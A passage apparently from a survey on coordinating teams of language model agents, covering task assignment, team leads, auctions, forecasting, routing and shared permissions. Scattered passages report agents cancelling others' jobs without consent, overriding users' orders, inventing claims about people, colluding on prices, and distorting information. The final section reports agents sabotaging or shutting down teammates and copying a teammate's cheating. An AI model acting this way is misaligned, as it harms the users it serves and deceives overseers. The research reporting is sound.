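A robot notices a collision almost immediately, because it bumps into something or stops moving. Software agents can work for hours after their plans have become incompatible. Xu and colleagues, in their study of pull requests, distinguish three levels of conflict:

- Text: both agents changed the same lines, or one deleted what the other changed. Git reports this at the merge.
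- Build: the changes merge, but the program won't compile or fails an automatic check. For example, one agent adds a required input to a function while the other writes code that calls the function in its old form.
- Semantic: the program builds but behaves wrongly, because the agents made contradictory assumptions. One might store prices in cents while the other reads them as dollars.

The reported conflict rates count only textual conflicts, so the full rates are probably higher. Dividing work into territories protects agents less than it protects robots, because an agent can break another agent's file without opening it.

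The longer a clash stays hidden, the more work the agents build on it. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose the team merges every h hours, each merge and test takes c hours of work, and k clashes occur per hour. A clash stays hidden for half the interval on average. If all the work in that time is lost, the cost per hour is:

c/h + kh/2

This is lowest when h = √(2c/k). If a merge takes six minutes (0.1 hours) and a clash occurs every five hours (k = 0.2), the team should merge once an hour. If clashes rise with the number of pairs of agents, going from four agents to eight makes them almost five times as frequent, and the best interval falls to 28 minutes. Larger teams then spend more of their time merging, which is one way coordination overhead can grow with team size.

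Frequent merging helps only if someone checks the result. In one run that Du and colleagues traced, an ordinary team accepted 168 changes locally but merged only two pull requests. A Relic team accepted 118 changes and merged 76 pull requests. After repeated failures, its agents had adopted a rule that anyone changing how parts of the program connect must compare the change with the written specification and show current test results before approval.

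Writing such a rule down helps less than enforcing it in software. Du and colleagues gave new agents the rules an earlier team had developed. The agents passed 25.4% of test cases with no rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The difference between the last two is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

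## Should one agent assign the work in a language model team?

Teams of language model agents usually do better when tasks are divided before the work starts, but an agent doesn't have to divide them. In one experiment, agents did better when a short script assigned their coding tasks than when they chose their own. Adding a team lead helped a lot when agents shared a budget, made no difference when they shared a food order or booking, and made results worse in one case where they competed for test machines.

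A central allocator can pool information that would otherwise be scattered across the team, and it can make one decision where several agents might make conflicting ones. The central planners in the robot experiments usually had both advantages. A language model leading a team may have only the second, because its teammates keep their own contexts and report only part of the information in them.

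### Twenty coding tasks, assigned or chosen

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write 20 small Python functions, each with its own file and tests. The functions made up a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a program for drawing graphics. The researchers varied how many of the functions depended on others. The last two columns of the table show the largest speedup five agents could achieve if every function took equally long to write.

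| Structure | Tasks in a chain | Independent tasks | Limit under Amdahl's law | Best possible schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the first experiment, a script assigned every task before the run. It gave the independent tasks to the agents in turn and each chain of dependent tasks to a single agent. In the second, the agents saw a shared task list, talked to one another and claimed tasks themselves.

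When tasks were assigned, the speedups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, with highly parallel work gaining the most from extra agents and highly serial work gaining almost nothing. On highly parallel work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini fell short of the Amdahl limit, while Claude was not significantly below it. But the true limit is higher, because the other agents could do independent tasks while one worked through a chain of dependent tasks, as in the web-shop backlog. The teams were further from the ideal than this comparison suggests.

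The median speedup was 1.36 with assigned tasks and 0.88 with self-assignment, so a typical self-assigned team took longer than one agent working alone. Self-assigned teams also had a median of 19 test failures during a run, compared with 4 for the others. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the difference in failures to three kinds of conflict:

- Concurrent writes: two agents edit the same file at once, and one silently overwrites the other's work.
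- Rewrites: an agent replaces a file that a teammate wrote in an earlier round.
- Out-of-order work: an agent attempts a function before the functions it depends on exist.

In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same task in the first round. They wrote their replies at the same time, so none could see the others' claims. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

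The software already locked a file while an agent was writing to it, and it didn't let agents claim tasks that depended on unfinished ones. But a lock presumably can't stop a teammate from replacing the file later, and an agent could write code for a task without claiming it. One Claude agent reported that it had finished the code for tasks 6 to 16 while the team was still stuck on task 5. It sent the same message in 13 consecutive rounds.

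Idle agents wasted tokens whether tasks were assigned or self-assigned. In one Gemini run, 45% of replies were messages that achieved nothing, such as offers of help and congratulations to the agent doing the work. On highly serial tasks, assigned teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were 1.13 times as fast. In self-assigned teams, token use rose with team size, but speedup did not.

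Self-assignment did better on one measure, the delay caused by a slow agent. The median gap between the slowest agent's time in a round and the average was 1.42 seconds with self-assignment and 2.64 seconds with assigned tasks. The researchers' explanation is that faster agents were free to pick up unfinished work. But they measured only how long agents took within a round, which doesn't show directly that anyone took over a slow teammate's task. The time saved was also too small to make up for the conflicts.

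Self-assignment may have greater drawbacks than these results show. When self-assigned teams ran out of rounds, Mieczkowski and colleagues reran them up to twice and excluded any that still failed. All 91 reruns were for self-assigned teams.

The experiment supports giving each task a clear owner when the tasks are known in advance, but it doesn't show that a language model should be in charge. The central allocator was a script that already had a complete list of tasks and dependencies. A language model leading a team would usually have to work these out itself, using tokens and sometimes making mistakes.

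### Agents that work for different people

In that experiment, all the agents had the same job. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person but share one resource. It tests five models in 77 scenarios across four simulated environments. It mainly compares a team with one agent per user, whose members can message each other, with a single agent that serves all the users.

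| Environment | What the users share | Measure | Opus 5: one agent / team | Sonnet 5: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing | A token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Software release | Test machines and a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic | An appointment calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |
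| Personal assistants | A food order or booking | Orders and bookings that honour one user's request | 88% / 44% | 75% / 37% |

The single agent did better in every environment, although the researchers chose clinic scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle, which may have biased the clinic comparison in its favor. Unlike a team lead, the single agent hears from every user directly and does all the work itself, so it has both pooled information and sole control. To find out which of the two a team is missing, Paliskara and colleagues tried a different set of remedies in each environment.

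### A budget that nobody manages

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a token budget for jobs that run overnight, and the budget is too small to run every job. In one scenario, Nadia has 40 jobs that executives need for a decision on Monday, and Viktor has 10 experiments for a paper. Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a large job that can wait until Friday. Together they want 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs need 72 million, which leaves enough for five of Viktor's experiments.

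All the jobs start automatically, so somebody has to stop the less important ones. At their planned settings, the four users' jobs together use 320,000 tokens a minute. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when jobs that need 15 hours are about a third done. The group can lose nearly everything even if each agent looks after its own user reasonably well.

In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took at least one action, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. The larger teams' lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole decline.

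Other agents intervened too freely. The software let any agent cancel any job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped teammates' jobs without asking or telling the owner between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Another language model judged whether the owners had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's. Runs with these cancellations usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a score based on total value rewards behaviour that the owners of the cancelled jobs might well object to.

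Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could make changes to jobs, and in the other it could only advise the users' agents, which kept their controls. Both versions improved the team's score at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Even the advisory lead helped, which suggests that the teams had mainly lacked an agent responsible for choosing between users.

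When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources they used, the team beat the single agent in groups of 4 and 8 users. The comparison is uneven because every lead was told to spend tokens where they would achieve the most, without aiming for equal shares, while the single agent's instructions ended with a request to do its best for everyone. With the same advice, the single agent might have improved too. Provider errors also removed many runs, including 121 of 200 for Sonnet 5 teams of four under the strongest version of the lead.

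### Giving the team an order of priority

The software release environment separates the benefit of having a lead agent from the benefit of knowing the priority order. Four users each want a pull request merged before a deadline, and their agents share one or two machines that run the required tests. In the hardest scenario, the four requests need 130 minutes on one machine, but only 105 are available. The best plan drops the least important request, which corrects the formatting of some documentation examples, and merges the other three, including an urgent security fix.

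In all three scenarios, the single agent almost always merged requests in order of value. For any two requests that a team merged, it merged the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time. The table shows the value achieved with several remedies in the hardest scenario, as a percentage of the best plan's value.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 79% | 79% |
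| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team that knows the order and must drop the last request | 83% | 95% |
| Team with a lead, all of whom know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team with a lead, all of whom know the order and whose lead drops the last request | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without guidance made both the Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 teams worse. Opus 5 agents came close to the best plan when they had the order of priority and no lead. Adding a lead to the same instructions cut their score by more than half, but the lead did well once its first message named the request to leave out. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told to leave out the last request, because they could not tell from the order alone where to stop.

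Each of the last four rows comes from only four or five runs, while the others come from 16 to 20, so differences such as 83% versus 97% may be due to chance. The results still suggest trying a written order of priority before adding a lead. But a person has to supply that order, and the single agent had to work out the priorities from the users' messages.

### Pooling information without a boss

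The clinic environment has 17 to 52 agents, each handling one caller. The calendar is full, so an agent whose caller needs an urgent appointment has to move a routine patient and then find that patient another time.

Sometimes the facts that make a case urgent arrive in separate calls. Dennis, for example, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that can interact with it, so he needs a blood test today. In one version, he explains all this himself. In the other, he only asks to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic later to a different agent while calling about her own inhaler.

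Comparing the two versions roughly measures how much pooling information helps. The table shows the single agent's lead over the team in percentage points.

| Model | All facts in one call | Facts scattered across calls |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 10 | 8 |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the gap appeared only when the facts were scattered. For Opus 5 and Qwen, the team was behind in both versions, so missing information can't be the main reason. When Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases. In 57%, the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted. The agents most often gave these patients a later date instead of moving another patient's routine appointment.

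Agents in this environment could write notes on a patient's record that every other agent could read. Teams that could write notes but not send messages often did as well as teams that could do both, or better. In the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. For Qwen, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Only GPT-5.6-terra did better with messages, by about three points.

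In the computing environment, which had no shared notes, Opus 5 teams earned 30% of the best possible value when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't. Messages therefore seem most useful when agents have no other way to share what they know. Notes also have an advantage over messages, because the writer doesn't need to know who will handle the patient next.

Better instructions closed the gap without a lead agent. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to try hard for a same-day appointment before offering an alternative, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Both results are higher than the single agent's, but the single agent did not receive these instructions.

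### When the deciding agent hasn't read its messages

In the fourth environment, the agents are personal assistants arranging one food order, restaurant reservation or trip for 4 to 16 people. One person has made a specific request. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks the team not to spend its $92 budget on the expensive certified gluten-free meals. He wants two side dishes instead, which leaves enough money for everyone else's dinner.

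The teams usually passed such requests on, but often too late. The request reached the inbox of the agent placing the order in 94% to 99% of completed orders and bookings, but it was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67%. Messages waited until the recipient's current turn ended, so the agent could place the order before seeing the request. Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had it in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it did not.

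The researchers took team runs that had failed and repeated them with different remedies.

| Change | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can place the order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each item and sign-off by every agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

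Many failed runs succeed on a second try, so the results are best compared with the first row. Giving a lead sole control over the order made almost no difference. One agent then made the final decision, but nothing ensured that it had read the request. Blocking orders while messages were unread raised success by 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5.

Some failures had other causes. In 65% to 77% of team runs, an agent changed the order or booking against the request, for example by removing an item the person wanted. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent made up a claim about somebody. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish how much either behaviour contributed to the teams' lower success.

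Another test added written house rules that required agents to consult everyone before ordering and to get permission before changing another person's items. Success rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, in new runs rather than repeats of failed ones. But most runs still included a change that went against the request.

People who share a booking may have no common manager who could appoint a lead. But the company that runs the booking service can block orders while messages are unread. Neither this nor shared notes requires anyone to be in charge. When the problem is missing information, changing the shared software may be easier and more effective than appointing a lead.

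### A commander with a bad radio

A team with a central allocator depends on the allocator's connection to everyone else. Ullah and colleagues measured this in a simulation of region defence. Four defenders worked under a commander, bid for tasks in an auction, or chose tasks independently. In the auction team, each defender's model could adjust its bids only within narrow limits, and a program assigned the tasks.

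Excluding the runs with falsified reports, intruders got through in 32% of runs against the commander's team, 29% against the independent defenders and 15% against the auction team. On a perfect network, two or more independent defenders were committed to the same task in 68% of the once-per-second checks, which never happened in the auction team. Because of this duplication, the independent defenders left known intruders unpursued 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the auction team.

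The commander avoided duplication almost completely, but it assigned the task of scouting for unseen intruders only 16 times in 39,077 answers. Intruders went unseen 59% of the time against the commander's team and 41% of the time against the auction team. A single decision maker can prevent conflicting choices and still make the same bad choice for the whole team.

Worse networks hurt the commander's team most. Its failure rate rose by 10 percentage points with bursts of lost messages, 12 with false reports from one defender, and 18 with short-range radios, though only the last increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. The auction team's failure rate changed by at most 5 points in any condition. With short-range radios, only 61% of the commander's orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, whereas an auction-team defender that lost contact could still act on its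 own bids.

These teams used a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On a perfect network, intruders got through in 15 of 60 runs with Flash-Lite as commander and in 8 with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. With false reports, they got through in 22 runs with Flash-Lite and 4 with Sol. Much of the commander's weakness may therefore have come from the model rather than from central control, although a stronger model would not stop the radio from losing orders.

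Here, as in the coding experiment, the successful arrangement used an ordinary program to settle who did what, so the language models did not have to negotiate. Discussion can work much less well. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of four ways for language models to plan for robot teams, in which robots that debated until they agreed had the lowest success rate. Mixed designs did best, and the central planner handled larger teams worst.

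### A leader that leaves robots to act

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DynaHMRC*, tested one such mixed design. Each robot in a simulated home has its own language model, and the team organises itself in four stages:

1. Each robot describes what it can do. A drone can reach high shelves, for example, while an arm fixed to a table can only handle objects within reach.
2. Each proposes a division of the work and argues for itself as leader.
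3. The robots vote. If the vote stays tied after several rounds, another language model picks the winner.
4. The leader's plan guides the team, but each robot chooses its own actions from what it sees. The robots discuss progress at intervals, and the leader updates the plan.

The robots had to find and pack objects, sort coloured blocks or make sandwiches. Yu and colleagues compared their system with COHERENT, in which one language model receives every robot's observations and issues every command. The figures below are success rates when nothing unexpected happened.

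| Kinds of robot in the team | COHERENT | DynaHMRC with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 80% |
| 3 | 53% | 80% |
| 4 | 56% | 86% |

COHERENT's central model had all the information but did not always use it well. In one failure, it misjudged how much of the task was complete, and all the robots stood idle. A report of a failed grasp or a blocked route can also be out of date by the time the central model makes its next decision, while the robot that ran into the problem can respond directly.

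The comparison depends partly on how well models handle long inputs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might make better use of everything a central planner receives. The teams were also small. DynaHMRC's advantage was less consistent when a robot dropped out partway through. With GPT-4o, it beat COHERENT in three of the four team changes tested but lost the fourth, 41% to 52%.

Removing the leader still cut success from 85% to 72% in a version of DynaHMRC that used a small model trained for these tasks. But the initial plan could also hold the team back, because some robots kept too strictly to their assigned roles. One robot, for example, waited for a teammate to finish searching when it could have joined the search.

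In the 2025 paper *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar advantage in leaving some decisions to the workers. They compared an orchestrator, which controls every agent's actions, with a planner, which gives the agents a plan to carry out themselves. The planner handled simultaneous actions better and made fuller use of the agents. It also assigned tasks better when it had explicit information about each worker's abilities, especially when some workers were poor at their tasks.

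## Can language model agents bid for tasks reliably?

Language model agents can't yet bid reliably if each has to predict its own chance of success. In one test on real software bugs, four of six models forecast their success less accurately than if they had always stated their average success rate. Auctions have worked better when software learned the bids from past results. But there is little evidence that, at equal cost, they beat a central router, which is a program or model that assigns each task directly.

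### What goes into a bid

A robot can compute its bid from its distance to an object and its battery charge. An agent has no such measurements, so its bid has to come from something else:

- A stated price. In *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market, agents read a task's description and reward, then submit a sealed price with a written proposal.
- A predicted chance of success, which the agent states before it starts.
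- A token estimate, which software converts into an expected cost.
- A record of past results, which spares the agent from predicting anything.

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, combine a predicted chance of success with a token estimate. They assume that the buyer pays only for success and fines the agent for failure. The lowest price at which the agent breaks even is then:

b = (c + f(1 − p)) / p

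Here c is the expected token cost, f is the fine and p is the chance of success.

Suppose a task costs $0.10 in tokens and the fine for failure is $2. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time and reports 0.8. Agent B succeeds 50% of the time but reports 0.95. A bids $0.63 and B bids $0.21, so B wins, and the expected success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With an accurate forecast, B would have bid $2.20. Kalra and Martinoli's robot market lost its advantage only when position errors were large compared with the spacing between tasks, but in this example one overconfident bidder is enough to send the task to the worse agent.

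### How well agents predict their own results

Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models 93 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They asked each model to forecast its chance of fixing each bug in one attempt and the number of tokens it would need, then compared these forecasts with actual attempts.

| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
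| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,800 | 56,000 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,800 | 35,800 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,300 | 53,100 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,600 | 4,000 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,900 | 25,000 | −0.195 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,600 | 28,300 | −0.305 |

Skill is based on the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A model that always stated its average success rate would have a skill of zero, and a negative skill is worse than that.

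The models were almost equally good at fixing the bugs, but their confidence varied widely, so an auction based on their forecasts would mostly have ranked them by confidence. The models also underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. Some of that error may come from the question, because the models could run tests and revise their work during the attempts, which takes far more tokens than writing a single patch.

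Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including how over- or underconfident it had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. Skill improved from −0.107 to −0.022 but stayed below zero. The summary corrected the models' overall confidence, but they still could not predict well enough which tasks they would fail, and an auction needs those predictions to match tasks to agents. All six models have successors, which may forecast better.

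These errors affected how much the models earned in a simulated auction, where each model bid alone against a random maximum price between $0 and $1 and was fined $2 for failure. At a stated 63% chance of success, the break-even price is at least $1.16, so GPT-5.2 usually bid too high to win. It won 5% of the auctions and earned less than a cent per task. With perfect knowledge of which bugs it could fix, it would have earned 38.5 cents. Gemini won 85% and earned 30 cents, the most of any model. Its overconfidence was profitable because it could fix four in five bugs and, bidding alone, could not take tasks from a better-suited model.

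### Stated bids against a central router

In a second experiment, the six models competed for 50 of the tasks. Each stated a price and a chance of success, and software chose the bid with the highest expected value to the operator. If the first attempt failed, a different model made the second. For comparison, a central router replaced the bidding. The router was a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that read the task and the list of available models and chose one.

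| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 makes both attempts | 24 |
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, bidders know their own record | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |

The two runs of the same market differ by six tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the market or the router is better. Fradkin and Krishnan gave the market and the router the same models and time limits but did not hold token use equal. They think the market's lead over GPT-5.2 in the first run came mainly from having several models to choose from. In the second run, Gemini bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly, much like agent B in the example.

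Krishnan's essay *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports that work cost four times as much and turned out worse when a frontier model managed the other models than when the models competed in a market. A central allocator can therefore be expensive too, if it is a costly model that stays involved throughout.

### Learning what to bid

Another approach is to train the bids. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which each agent buys an unfinished task, carries out one step and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward for a correct answer. Suppose an agent buys a research question for 2 cents, spends 1 cent finding a useful document and sells the question with the document for 5 cents, making a profit of 2 cents. If the document had been useless, later agents would have offered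 less.

Each agent uses a small neural network, rather than its language model, to choose its bids. The network learns from past sales what a task is worth to the agent and how far below that value to bid. Another language model, the assessor, helps by scoring how relevant each agent is at every step.

Gemp and colleagues compared the market with a single agent that controlled the whole process. In the News Market test, agents searched separate collections of documents to answer questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs. Costs are in US cents per task and include the cost of the assessor.

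| Test | Market | Central agent, same model | Central agent, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | 73.4% for 0.102¢ | 48.4% for 0.035¢ | 78.8% for 1.060¢ |
| HotpotQA | 85.0% for 0.344¢ | 84.8% for 0.042¢ | 91.2% for 1.677¢ |

On News Market, the market performed nearly as well as the stronger model at a tenth of the cost, but it cost three times as much as the central agent using the same model as the market. On HotpotQA, it cost eight times as much as the central agent and was no more accurate. The assessor accounted for 94% of the market's cost on HotpotQA. It compares every agent with the current task, which is part of what a central router does.

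A test on olympiad mathematics comes closest to comparing an auction with a central router at equal compute. In the auction, agents bid to improve a solution or to submit it unchanged. The auction solved 74.8% of problems with 0.28 revisions per problem, while the router solved 72.6% with 0.24. The difference is statistically significant, but the auction had been trained on similar problems and the router worked only from a prompt, so a trained router might have done as well.

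Training doesn't guarantee good bids either. On News Market, one learning method reached 73.4% and another only 40.0%. The weaker method compared the profit from each sale with the agent's earlier average. As competition reduced profits, even winning bids fell below that average and were treated as failures, so the agents learned to bid too low.

### Routing by record, subcontracting and outsourcing

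Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, do without bids. Each agent keeps a queue of tasks and a record of its success rate on each type of task. It decides whether to pass a task to a neighbour with a formula, so routing needs no extra model calls. For agent i and neighbour j, the score is:

R = Bᵢ − Bⱼ + V(qⱼ − qᵢ)

B is the number of tasks of that type an agent has waiting or in progress, q is its success rate on them, and V sets how much success matters relative to workload. The agent forwards the task to the neighbour with the highest score if that score is above 1. Suppose an agent with 12 tasks and a success rate of 0.5 has a neighbour with 20 tasks and a success rate of 0.75. The agent forwards the task if V is 80, because the score is 12, but keeps it if V is 0, because the score falls to −8.

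In a group of three agents running different small models, raising V from 0 to 80 increased accuracy on mathematics problems from 44% to 74%. At V = 80, the agent running Qwen, the strongest model, gave about 99% of the final answers. The mixed group averaged 66.5% across three benchmarks and a group of three Qwen agents averaged 66.1%, so a central rule that sent every task to Qwen agents would have been about as accurate.

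DEALS also completed tasks 4.7 to 22.7 times as fast as AgentNet, an earlier decentralised system. But AgentNet handles one task at a time, while each DEALS agent can work on nine. The comparison did not include any existing central router that takes workload into account.

*Markets, Not Planners* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLance, which uses prices to allocate tasks. According to Gemp and colleagues, contractors compete for a job and can auction parts of it to others, as in Smith's 1980 protocol. Each contractor estimates only its own costs, and one central model estimates value. Huang and colleagues point out that allocation in AgentLance requires extra model calls.

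Several of the same researchers tested a related market in simulation. Li, Li, Liu and colleagues report in *Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions* that the market achieved a higher success rate than a central planner. A model picks the winner of each job by weighing price against reputation. Agents can also sell licences to use methods that worked, which reduced total costs. The study did not compare the market and the planner at equal cost, and the tasks were not real.

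*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) studies when an agent should hire another agent. For each part of a job, the agent compares the cost of doing it itself with a contractor's price plus the costs of delay, data transfer, integration and risk. Average savings were 41.8% in simulations but 20.3% on 240 real tasks. When the agent no longer made some of its choices at random, savings on the real tasks fell to 1.9%, so the cost estimates alone found few of the opportunities to save. These figures measure savings from outsourcing, not an advantage over a central router.

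### Quick offers and matching prices

Good bids help only if the agent choosing between them compares them properly. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, and found that agents tended to accept the first offer they received. A task auction with this bias would favour fast bidders over suitable ones. Software can reduce the problem by holding all bids until a deadline and presenting them in random order.

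Bidders can also stop competing. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, all with the same wholesale costs and each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

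Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the second is less certain. Identical sellers that compete fiercely should also end up with equal prices, close to cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. Its seller agents could start keeping prices high without a channel for coordinating, and warnings in their instructions were often not enough to prevent this.

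In a task auction, collusion raises the cost of hiring outside agents. It can also do harm when one person owns every agent and the payments are only internal credits, because if all the agents ask the same price, the prices contain no information about which one suits the task.

An agent that bids for a person also has to know what that person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees talked briefly with Claude about their reading tastes, and agents then traded books for them. The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for random guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. In repeated runs, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

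### Which auction assumptions hold?

The guarantees for robot auctions depend on several assumptions, and agents meet only some of them.

- Accurate bids: this mostly fails when agents predict their own success or cost. Records and trained bids do better.
- Honest bids: a robot's designer writes its bidding formula, but an agent can decide what to report. Some agents in Huang, Jiang and colleagues' simulations distorted or withheld information to improve their own payoff.
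- A shared objective: this holds roughly when one user starts all the agents for one job. It fails when they serve different people or have instructions to maximise their own profit.
- Cheap bidding: this depends on the design. DEALS needs no extra model calls, while the HotpotQA market spent most of its budget on assessing agents.
- Delivered messages: software rarely loses messages between agents on one system, but agents can act before reading them, as the personal assistants in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments did.
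- Checkable results: this holds fairly well for code with good tests. It is much weaker for research or design, where checking may take as much work as the task.
- Diminishing gains: this often fails for related programming tasks, such as the login service and account page in the web-shop backlog, because doing one makes the other easier.

### What payment rules and reputation can repair

A second-price rule removes one reason to misstate a bid. The lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest price, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid. An agent that bids above its break-even price may lose a profitable job, and one that bids below it may win an unprofitable one. Language model agents seem to respond to such rules. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that allocation rules designed for rational participants worked as intended more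 consistently with language models than with people.

A truthful bid can still be wrong, because the payment rule gives an agent a reason to report what it believes but doesn't improve its estimate. In the earlier example, agent B would receive A's price of $0.63 when it succeeded. It would succeed only half the time and pay the $2 fine otherwise, so it would lose about $0.79 per task on average.

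Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, a more general family of truthful rules, pay each winner according to how its participation affects the others. Bhatt and colleagues note that these mechanisms can require a subsidy and are vulnerable to collusion. The second-price rule needed subsidies in Gemp and colleagues' resale market because the seller received the highest bid but the buyer paid only the second-highest. A sole bidder paid nothing, and at one step the platform would have had to contribute $0.88.

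A reputation system assigns tasks using agents' past results instead of their forecasts. If A has succeeded on 16 of 20 similar tasks and B on 10 of 20, DEALS's smoothed success rates are 0.77 and 0.50, and A gets the job whatever B claims. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest also scoring how well an agent's past forecasts matched its results. But an average can't show which particular task an agent will fail. An agent can also protect its record by choosing easy tasks, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues' agents did prefer them when resources were tight. Reputation gives little protection if a poor performer can return under a new name.

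Paying only for verified work penalizes overconfident bidders if the payment affects them. It does in Gemp and colleagues' market, because the bidding networks learn from their profits. Some other systems remove agents that run out of money. In Fradkin and Krishnan's experiment, however, the operator paid the running costs and the prices were in internal credits. Telling a model that it will lose credits may influence its answer, but the loss itself has no effect unless software uses it to retrain, restrict or replace the agent.

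Payment rules also achieve little when all the bidders are copies of one model. The copies have much the same abilities and are likely to make the same forecasting errors, so their bids do little to help the auctioneer choose between them. Under a second-price rule, exact copies bid the same amount and the winner makes no profit, so separate owners would have no reason to take part. Gemp and colleagues found that a market with only one bidder at each step also failed, because that bidder offered almost nothing and the agents before it could not cover their costs. The market recovered when each step had several bidders with slightly different costs.

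Copies of the same model can still differ in how busy they are and what they have already read. When DEALS ran five copies of Qwen, giving more weight to success rates left accuracy on mathematics unchanged at 68.6%, but the queues still showed which agent was free. Software can measure a queue, or check which agent has already opened the relevant files, without asking the agents for bids.

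## What safety failures arise when agents share permissions or have conflicting instructions?

Agents that share permissions can lock one another out of a machine, undo one another's work, or use their own access to carry out a request from someone who had no right to make it. Copies of the same model have sabotaged each other when their instructions conflicted. Agents can also imitate a teammate's cheating, even if they rarely cheat alone.

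Some permissions only let an agent use a file or a tool, while others let it change what its teammates can do. For example, an agent with administrator rights on a shared server can shut down another agent with one command. A foraging robot can block a doorway, but it can't switch off another robot's motors. When two agents need the same resource, one with administrator rights can shut down the other instead of competing with it.

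### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that each program should have only the rights its current task requires. In the web-shop backlog, the agent fixing the date-format bug has to edit a few files and run some tests. It doesn't need to change customer records or create user accounts, and without those rights its mistakes can do less damage.

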